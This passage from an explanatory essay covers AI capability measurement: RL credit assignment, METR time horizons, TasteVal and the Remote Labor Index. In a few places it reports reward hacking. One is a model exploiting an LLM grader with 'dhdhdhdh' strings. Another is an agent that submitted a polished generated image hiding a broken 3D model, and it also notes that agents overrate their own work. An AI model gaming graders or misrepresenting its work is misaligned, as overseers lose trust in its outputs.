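Each term in the sum is the direction to move the weights to make one token more likely. The factor $(R-b)$ is positive for an attempt that did better than average, so training makes all its tokens more likely, and negative for one that did worse. This factor multiplies the whole sum, so the key idea and a pointless detour in the same attempt at a proof get the same credit.

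In Karpathy's example, three attempts in a hundred reach the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.03, so every token of a successful attempt gets a credit of 0.97 and every token of a failed one gets −0.03. Suppose that one of the three successes and 49 of the failures contain the same detour. Its total credit is 0.97 − 49 × 0.03 = −0.50, so training makes it less likely. A useful step that appears in all three successes and 17 failures gets 3 × 0.97 − 17 × 0.03 = +2.40. Karpathy's complaint about rewarding wrong turns leaves out that the method separates good steps from bad ones on average, though it can do so only by comparing many attempts.

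Karpathy also called the method "sucking supervision through a straw", and it is possible to estimate how narrow the straw is. A fair coin toss carries one bit of information, and an outcome that one could mostly have predicted carries less. When 3% of attempts succeed, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides on average

$$H = -0.03\log_2 0.03 - 0.97\log_2 0.97 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

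An attempt might run to 10,000 tokens, so the model gets about 0.00002 bits of feedback per token. Over a hundred attempts, it writes a million tokens and gets about 19 bits. That is slightly more than the 17 bits needed to specify one token of Llama 3's vocabulary. In pre-training, by contrast, every token of the text provides feedback on a prediction.

A few bits of feedback can still help a lot if they strengthen a skill the model already has in weak form. If the model lacks the skill entirely, every attempt fails and the outcomes provide no information. Karpathy gave Patel an example from Universe, an early OpenAI project in which he tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model, which succeeds often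 enough for the training to work.

More attempts help both when each result gives little information and when it is unclear which steps deserve credit, but scoring them is quick only when a program can do it. Tests can check a hundred pieces of code in minutes. If a partner at the consulting firm had to read a hundred draft assessments at half an hour each, getting those 19 bits would take her 50 hours. The firm would have to wait a year to score the decision to take on a client, and it could make that decision only once.

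### Ten years of running a business

Patel put a similar case to Sutton in their September 2025 interview. A start-up founder may get one clear outcome in ten years, when somebody buys the company or it fails. If she learned only by the policy gradient, she would wait a decade for at most one bit of information, then credit it equally to everything she had done. Founders learn much sooner. When a customer cancels and explains why, the founder can usually tell which of her decisions the customer means.

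Karpathy thinks people hardly use reinforcement learning for intellectual work. He told Patel that they use it more for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop. After solving a hard problem, a person reviews which parts went well, and Karpathy saw no equivalent of this in how models learned.

Sutton's answer was that reinforcement learning has long had a way to handle late rewards, called temporal-difference learning, which he helped develop. The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the chance of eventual success from its present situation $s$. When the situation changes, it takes the change in the estimate as its feedback:

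$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If signing a first large customer raises the founder's estimate from 10% to 15%, the decisions behind it immediately receive a credit of 0.05. That credit is only as accurate as the estimate, and people's estimates are often poor. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that experts develop reliable intuition only if their field is regular enough and gives them adequate feedback. A founder who was lucky once may draw the wrong lessons from all ten years. The fair comparison is therefore with people, who also struggle to learn from late feedback but can reason about causes in a way that the policy gradient can't.

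### Finer rewards and written criteria

Developers can reward intermediate steps instead of waiting for the final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested a grader trained on about 800,000 steps that people had labelled in solutions to maths problems. When this grader picked the best of many solutions to each problem, its choice was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on final answers. The experiment measured how well a grader can choose among finished solutions, which is easier than using its grades to train another model.

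DeepSeek tried step rewards for its R1 model but abandoned them, according to its 2025 report. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether one was right. They also warned that using a model as the grader can lead the model in training to exploit it. Karpathy gave Patel an example. A model in training suddenly seemed to be solving every maths problem perfectly, but its solutions began sensibly and then turned into strings of "dhdhdhdh". Such text was new to the grader, also a language model, which gave it full marks.

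A written list of criteria leaves the grader less to decide. For one of the firm's assessments, the grader might check whether the draft states the budget, names the main risk and follows the rule about excluded countries. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists to train a model on medical questions. It scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench, a test of health advice, than a model whose grader gave a single overall rating. But HealthBench also scores answers against written criteria, so the result shows that the model was better at meeting such criteria. Whether they describe good advice depends on the physicians who wrote them. The approach seems most promising for work that experts can describe in advance, such as a standard report, and less so for new research ideas, because nobody can list beforehand everything that would make one good.

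Developers may also be able to improve judgement without scoring it directly. Working through thousands of programming problems could teach a model to question its assumptions and drop a failing plan, habits that are useful almost everywhere. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and suggested that tasks with less checkable answers may not have seen the same speed-up. It found no acceleration on a test that gave models no external tools, though it had too little older data to rule one out. Judgement could still be improving steadily, but there are far fewer measurements of it than of programming and mathematics.

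### METR's judgement tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published some of those measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper examined how well public models do at work that could speed up AI research. On tasks with checkable results, the best models could by then finish work that takes a person about a week. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement.

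One task was to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The summary also quotes METR as placing Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models had been "clearly below the bar" a year before.

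These statements can both be true if the bar is lower than METR's standard for adopting a design. Faisal (2026) reads them this way in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writing that no design was good enough for METR to use and that "promising is not the same as usable". On that reading, the best model's designs went from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year, but the model had not yet produced one that METR wanted. The result would be easier to interpret alongside a success rate for human designers, since most people's ideas for new evaluations would probably fail too.

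In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) seems to have used the same material two months earlier; the five tasks on which it tested Opus 5.5 that September included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Scoring an argument takes far less time than designing an evaluation and requires no memory of earlier work, so forgetting or losing track can hardly explain the models' lower performance. However, the models were presumably graded against human ratings, so a model that disagreed with the raters would lose points even if it were right.

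The September tests also included Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Performance is measured by training time. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its strong results on this one. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though with some uncertainty.

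Two judgement tasks are not enough to establish a trend. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (Faisal). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, but he thought much more research was needed to understand this more fully.

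### The gap inside OpenAI

OpenAI reported something similar about its own staff's use of agents. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI's follow-up on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where the agents' performance remained uneven.

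EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did less well on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

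The difficulty of checking results doesn't fully explain the agents' failures. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which seems to require judgement, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users, even though programmers can test such code for correctness and speed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the weak point as core software engineering. A more likely explanation is that serving code has to fit a large private system whose requirements nobody has fully written down, while problems in a training run often show up in a few familiar graphs.

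Length doesn't seem to explain most of the failures either. Tasks in the longer group take twice as long, but the success rate falls only from 46% to 35%. If the odds of success change with length at the same rate for shorter tasks, agents would reach 80% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Faisal reports the same figure from the investor Ramez Naam, who used OpenAI's data. Accumulated errors probably don't explain why an agent fails a fifth of 16-minute tasks. It may have misunderstood the request or lacked knowledge that the employee took for granted.

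### TasteVal

The best model already does better than experts on one kind of research judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark provides the problem and measures the other two abilities. It has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and the researchers keep the details secret so that nobody can train on them.

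Two agents share the work, so that taste is tested separately from programming skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, which always runs on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the results. The Researcher then proposes the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. The 24 human experts had the same limits and coding agent, and began with 4 to 16 hours of paid background reading. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

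The main measure compares how much GPU time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score $s$:

$$M = \frac{C_{expert}(s)}{C_{model}(s)}$$

The researchers set $s$ to the final score of whichever run ended lower, and treat that run as having needed its whole budget to reach $s$. If the model needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40, $M$ is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 and cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because the results differed enormously between tasks, so it is more certain that Opus 5.5 beats these experts than by how much.

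Since December 2025 this measure has doubled about every three months for the leading models. The quality of their final results, regardless of GPU time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Much of the recent progress is therefore in reaching a good result sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute it mainly to better tuning and to moderately difficult adaptations of known methods. They found no component that was new to the literature in 540 official submissions from models or in the experts' submissions, so there is no evidence here that people were more inventive, at least within 40 hours of GPU time.

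The experts did have an advantage when the evidence was noisy. Two runs of the same experiment can differ by chance, so the experts with the strongest attempts first measured this variation and then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also combined several training runs in one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea halfway.

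The speed of feedback explains much of the difference between these results and METR's. Scoring a TasteVal submission typically takes under ten minutes, so a Researcher can try an idea, see its score and try another. A poor idea uses some GPU time, but the model learns from the result. A design for a new evaluation gets no score until somebody at METR reads it. Researchers may find out whether the evaluation is useful only after they have built it and run it on several models, so the model has to get most of the design right without trying it out.

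Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by withholding the scores on four tasks. They told the Researcher that a hidden score existed, but not how it would be computed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also favours the experts, who had seen their scores throughout. If Opus 5.5 lost half of its multiplier too, it would still be about level with the experts.

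Both models responded by building their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly took them from its training data, and they often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about what the hidden test contained. This is an early form of what the founder does when she decides which signs of progress to trust, years before anybody offers to buy the company.

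But even with the scores withheld, the models knew which problem to work on, and it had a definite answer. METR's designers have to decide what is worth measuring, and they know which evaluations METR already has, which earlier ideas failed and what its staff argue about. A model without that background could produce designs nobody wants even if its judgement were good. Researchers could test this by giving a model METR's past proposals, with the reasons for rejecting them, and seeing whether its designs improved. If they did, much of what looks like poor judgement would be a lack of local knowledge, as with a new analyst.

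## How long a task models can finish

METR is better known for giving models and skilled contractors the same unfamiliar tasks, mostly in programming, and timing the contractors. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. (The survey of agents described earlier used "horizon" to mean a number of actions.) The best public model's horizon was just under an hour in March 2025 and about a working week in November 2026.

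Those two numbers don't refute Karpathy, because of how METR obtains them, though they would come close if employee-level work were simply long work.

### From stopwatch to curve

METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical examples in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and asks them to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

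About four people typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. When it has no reliable times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks METR was using in early 2026 had times estimated this way.

An agent then attempts every task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Staff look through suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The next step is to fit a logistic curve to the successes and failures. If $p(t)$ is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, the curve is

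$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number $\alpha$ sets the model's general level, and $\beta$ sets how fast the odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. Fitting means choosing the two numbers that best match the results, with less weight on each task from a large family of similar ones. The horizons are then the points where the curve crosses 50% and 80%:

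$$h_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta} \qquad\qquad h_{80} = 2^{(\alpha-\ln 4)/\beta}$$

The $\ln 4$ is there because an 80% chance means odds of four to one.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems, calls this formula a convenient form, and nothing about how models reason requires it. The paper also tried a formula in which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs, and got nearly the same ranking of models and similar horizons.

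### GPT-5 as an example

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that month. These two points fix the whole curve. Between 25 minutes and 137 minutes the task doubles in length 2.45 times while the odds fall from four to one to even, so

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(137/25)} \approx \frac{1.386}{2.45} \approx 0.565$$

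Each doubling multiplies the odds by about 0.57. A working day of 8 hours is another 1.81 doublings beyond the 50% point, which gives

$$p(480) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.565 \times 1.81}} \approx 0.26$$

The curve therefore predicts that GPT-5 succeeds about a quarter of the time on tasks that take a person a whole day.

This curve is flatter than accumulating errors alone would produce. If GPT-5 had the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and only a 9% chance of finishing the 8-hour task. The curve is probably flatter because tasks of equal length aren't equally hard for a model. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

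Nguyen and Fithian found the same thing across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each run had succeeded or failed independently with the probability given by the fitted curve. So a 50% horizon mostly doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each task of that length. An employer who learns which jobs a model can do may get a success rate much higher than 50% by handing over only those. But trying again won't help much with the others, just as voting didn't help with the hard positions in the checkers puzzle.

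### The measurements up to November 2026

METR's first data, released in March 2025, showed the horizon of leading models doubling about every seven months since 2019. Growth then seemed to speed up. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, and he took GPT-5's result as a sign that progress was somewhat, but not dramatically, faster than before.

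In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives old and new estimates for the same models. The table shows some of them in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and I converted it from hours.

| Model | Added by METR | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
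|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 720 (318–3,960) |

GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% when METR introduced new tasks, although the model itself had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The measured doubling time for models' horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 days on the new ones.

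The intervals get very wide towards the bottom of the table. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 few were left. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. Small choices in the analysis began to matter more, and in March METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures in the table predate the fix. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

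Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer. According to Faisal, who relays a report in The Information, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the length of task models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is near the top of the range Cotra forecast, and models reached it a month before the forecast date.

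It is tempting to check this against GPT-5. Fifteen months separate August 2025 from November 2026, so

$$137 \text{ minutes} \times 2^{15/3.6} \approx 2{,}460 \text{ minutes} \approx 41 \text{ hours}$$

The almost perfect agreement with a 40-hour week means very little, because the 137 minutes come from the suite of 170 tasks and the 3.6 months from the November one. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the 228 tasks gives 64 hours, and the ends of that estimate's interval give 35 and 144 hours. Comparing two models is reasonably safe only if METR tested both on the same tasks.

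### What the hours stand for

A 40-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not the time the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write code in one go. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so McKinsey's agent could read proposals all year without showing a long horizon. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

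The task lengths are also based on how long the work takes someone new to the project. METR compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers, and thinks their times probably overstate what an expert would need for equivalent work in a familiar job. A contractor may spend three days of a five-day task reading code that the regular programmer already knows. On such a task, a horizon of one working week corresponds to perhaps two days of the regular programmer's work.

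This matters for the argument about continual learning. Patel values a human video editor for what she has learned about his channel over six months. METR's contractors start with no such experience, so the measure leaves out the advantage that Patel says models can't acquire. The horizon could keep doubling for years, and we still couldn't tell from it whether that advantage had shrunk.

The graph also doesn't show what share of jobs models can do. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. For some work, the time a task takes a human is a poor predictor of whether a model can do it. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between the two on questions about videos.

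METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In the original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be a thousand lines long when a hundred would be enough, which was one of Karpathy's complaints.

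Ramez Naam calculated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI's own tasks and, Faisal reports, nine minutes from Google DeepMind's data. Estimates extrapolated from METR's graph were 41 and 33 times as long, or about 11 hours and 5 hours respectively. Some of that gap probably comes from how task length is measured. A task that takes an OpenAI engineer 16 minutes might take a contractor two hours, because the engineer already knows the system. That would explain a factor of seven or eight, leaving a factor of five to be explained by something else, such as vague requests or stricter standards. Naam also found that the gap had roughly tripled since June, so progress on METR's kind of task seems to carry over only partly to the tasks staff do.

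### Fifty per cent and higher standards

When the May results caused alarm online, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He pointed out that the graph covers only software, that nobody had data at 95% or 99%, and that an engineer's real projects may last months or years.

He is right about reliability, and GPT-5's curve shows how much the horizon depends on the success rate required. Extending the curve to higher success rates gives a 95% horizon of under 4 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. The 99% estimate is unreliable because it lies at the far end of a curve fitted mainly to other tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. A few faulty tasks would also spoil the result, because a perfect model would score only 98% if 2%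 of the tasks were impossible.

METR expects horizons at higher standards to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends look alike. This is weaker evidence than it seems. From the formulas above,

$$\frac{h_{50}}{h_{80}} = 2^{\ln 4/\beta}$$

so if the slope $\beta$ stays about the same from model to model, the two horizons have to grow together. METR (2026) acknowledges that the 80% figure isn't fully independent, since the curve has only two parameters. It even notes an odd side effect, that a model which gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the fitted curve. The title of a reanalysis by Moss (2026), *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, puts the error in the 80% horizons at an order of magnitude.

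How useful a 50% success rate is depends on who checks the work. A reader commenting under Marcus's article argued that a team that reviews everything can keep the successes and discard the rest, while a company that sends output straight to customers can't. Suppose a task takes a person 40 hours, a model succeeds half the time, and a reviewer needs 4 hours to tell whether it has. The expected human time is 4 hours plus half of 40, or 24 hours, so delegating saves 16. That is a large saving, but it depends on supervision. Employee-level work is defined as needing little supervision, so the higher standards are the relevant ones for it. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer can recognise a failure, which is easy with tests and much harder with a recommendation about a client.

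Marcus also suspected that recent gains came more from scaffolds and tools such as code interpreters than from bigger models. He may be right, and that matters for judging what the network can do alone. But METR tests agents with their tools, and an employer would use them that way too.

His last objection was that exponential growth ends. He compared the forecasts to predicting that a baby who doubled its weight in four months would weigh a trillion pounds by college. Six months later the trend still held, though that is weak evidence about the next six years. Moss fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

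### What happens to the trend under reanalysis

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the straight line in METR's formula. They replaced $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve $f$, shared by all the models, that can only rise or stay level:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $j$ labels the model. The fitted $f$ is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so 20-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than 3-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

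Their estimates predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same results. They also plotted each model's ability $\alpha_j$ without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, it almost matched METR's horizons. They don't dispute the exponential trend, and this result suggests that the steady rise doesn't depend much on getting the conversion to minutes right.

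*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) separately examined METR's figures for how long people take on each task. METR treats each figure as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts or on a guess. Leaving out people who failed also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and counting those attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

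The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The arithmetic explains why. If every human time is wrong by the same factor $c$, then

$$\log_2(c\,h) = \log_2 c + \log_2 h$$

and the whole trend line shifts up or down without changing its slope. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot* similarly observed that many curves other than the logistic one give an exponential trend.

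These criticisms undermine the exact number of hours, but not the rapid growth in the length of well-specified software tasks that models can finish. An error that changes with task length could still distort the growth rate. ErnestScribbler gives one example that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger contractors, the long tasks would look too short and the true growth would be faster than reported.

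The November suite could also err in the other direction. Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates, and if those are too high for the longest tasks, the latest horizons are too long. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that nothing guarantees a straight line beyond the roughly 30 hours that the older tasks covered. If there is another flat stretch between two days and a week, models could cross it with very little improvement. The figure of 3.6 months is probably about right for 2025 and 2026, since results on the older tasks pointed to a similar pace, but the estimate of a working week is less certain.

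### Surges or a gradual rise

With GPT-5's slope, METR's curve also implies that raising models' chance of success on tasks of a fixed length from 10% to 90% takes 7.8 doublings of the horizon, or 28 months at 3.6 months per doubling. People who do such tasks could go from hardly noticing the models to being largely replaceable at them within two and a half years.

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) calls such a jump a "crashing wave" and contrasts it with a "rising tide". Its researchers studied thousands of real tasks from across the economy, using workers' evaluations. They found that models were improving quickly but more smoothly than METR's results would suggest, and that sudden jumps were the exception.

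The two findings are compatible. Nguyen and Fithian mention that in the MIT data, the time a task takes a person only weakly predicted whether a model would succeed. If length has little to do with difficulty, a better model improves a little on short and long tasks alike. Length is a good predictor on METR's software tasks, so models improve there on short tasks first and then on progressively longer ones. Most jobs mix many kinds of task, so the MIT pattern is probably the better guide to them. If so, an analyst at the consulting firm would see models get somewhat better each year at nearly everything she does, and the firm would have to keep deciding which parts of her work to give them.

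## Results on paid projects and office work

The consulting firm could choose which work to hand over to agents by testing them on jobs that people have already been paid to do. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) does this with freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the index with Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models. In October 2025, the month of Karpathy's interview, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects well enough for a client to accept the result. By July 2026, the best agent completed about 16%.

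### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the work for *Remote Labor Index* by advertising on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and buying samples of past jobs for an average of $41 each. They also got permission to use some digital work they found elsewhere. After several rounds of checking, they had 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, 3D modelling, game development, video, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

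Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's, and each decides whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. The researchers had tried scoring with detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

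The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems because nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' second check on every deliverable that passed is a better safeguard.

The standard is high in one respect, since a second freelancer given the same brief wouldn't always match the first either. In other respects the index is easier than a job, because it leaves out work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months to see the result. Each project is also separate, so an agent gets no credit for learning what a regular client likes. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could score 100% and still do worse than people at the kinds of work the index excludes.

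### From six projects to 38

The agents of October 2025 often failed in basic ways. In about 400 evaluations, the judges found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in 18%, and inconsistencies in 15%, with some deliverables having several of these faults. One video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Some drawings looked like a child's, and a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing, and code for interactive charts.

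Mazeika and colleagues think many failures happened because the agents couldn't check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. The agents succeeded mainly on cheaper projects. Manus, the best of them, would have earned $1,720 for its six successes, or about $287 each, less than half the average project price.

The scores below come from the paper, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last column gives each percentage as a number of projects.

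| Model or agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The differences near the top of the table amount to one or two projects and could easily be due to chance. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5's true rate could be from about 12% to 21%.

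The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* first reported Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the judges had seen its work on only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the tests were complete. Failing all 22 of the others would have lowered its score to 14.6%. The revised score of 15.8% suggests that it passed three of them once the restrictions ended. By early December neither organisation appeared to have published a later result, so there is no score yet for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Some people still quote much older scores. For example, *DAYJOB* (2026), an October paper on another work benchmark, gives 2.5% as the best result on the index.

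Part of the sixfold rise comes from a better setup. In 2025 an agent could spend at most $30 on a project. In July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a GPU if the project needed one. They worked in Claude Code or Codex, with an added tool for clicking and typing in ordinary programs. Opus 4.8 also had this setup, so it is the fairest comparison for Fable 5, which succeeded almost twice as often.

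At these success rates, a client who can't tell beforehand which projects an agent will manage may not save money by trying it first. If success doesn't depend on price, trying the agent saves 15.8% of the freelancer's price on average, before the cost of the attempt. That is $100 for a project at the mean price and $32 at the median, while an attempt by Fable 5 can cost up to $150. Many attempts presumably cost less, but somebody also has to check the result.

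One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety thinks a client would have rejected the ring, as well as Fable 5's work on two other projects, the tree-care advertisement and a floor plan with images of a redesigned bathroom.

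### The critic and the judge

The Center for AI Safety found it especially useful to give each agent a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. After the working agent finishes a version of the project, the critic, a separate agent, opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief, as a demanding client would. The working agent then revises, and the two repeat this until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. This loop lets an agent use a larger budget to produce better work.

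But the loop stops too early if the critic accepts work too easily, and there is evidence that AI critics do. To save the cost of human judges, the researchers built an automated one that opened the agent's work and the professional's in the right applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. They set its threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models and agents, as human judges had. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

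The bathroom project shows one way this can happen. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the finished room, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A person who opens the model sees the problem immediately, while an agent that handles 3D software badly may judge by the picture. The researchers think the scores are inflated mainly because grading the work takes the same computer skills that the agents doing it lack.

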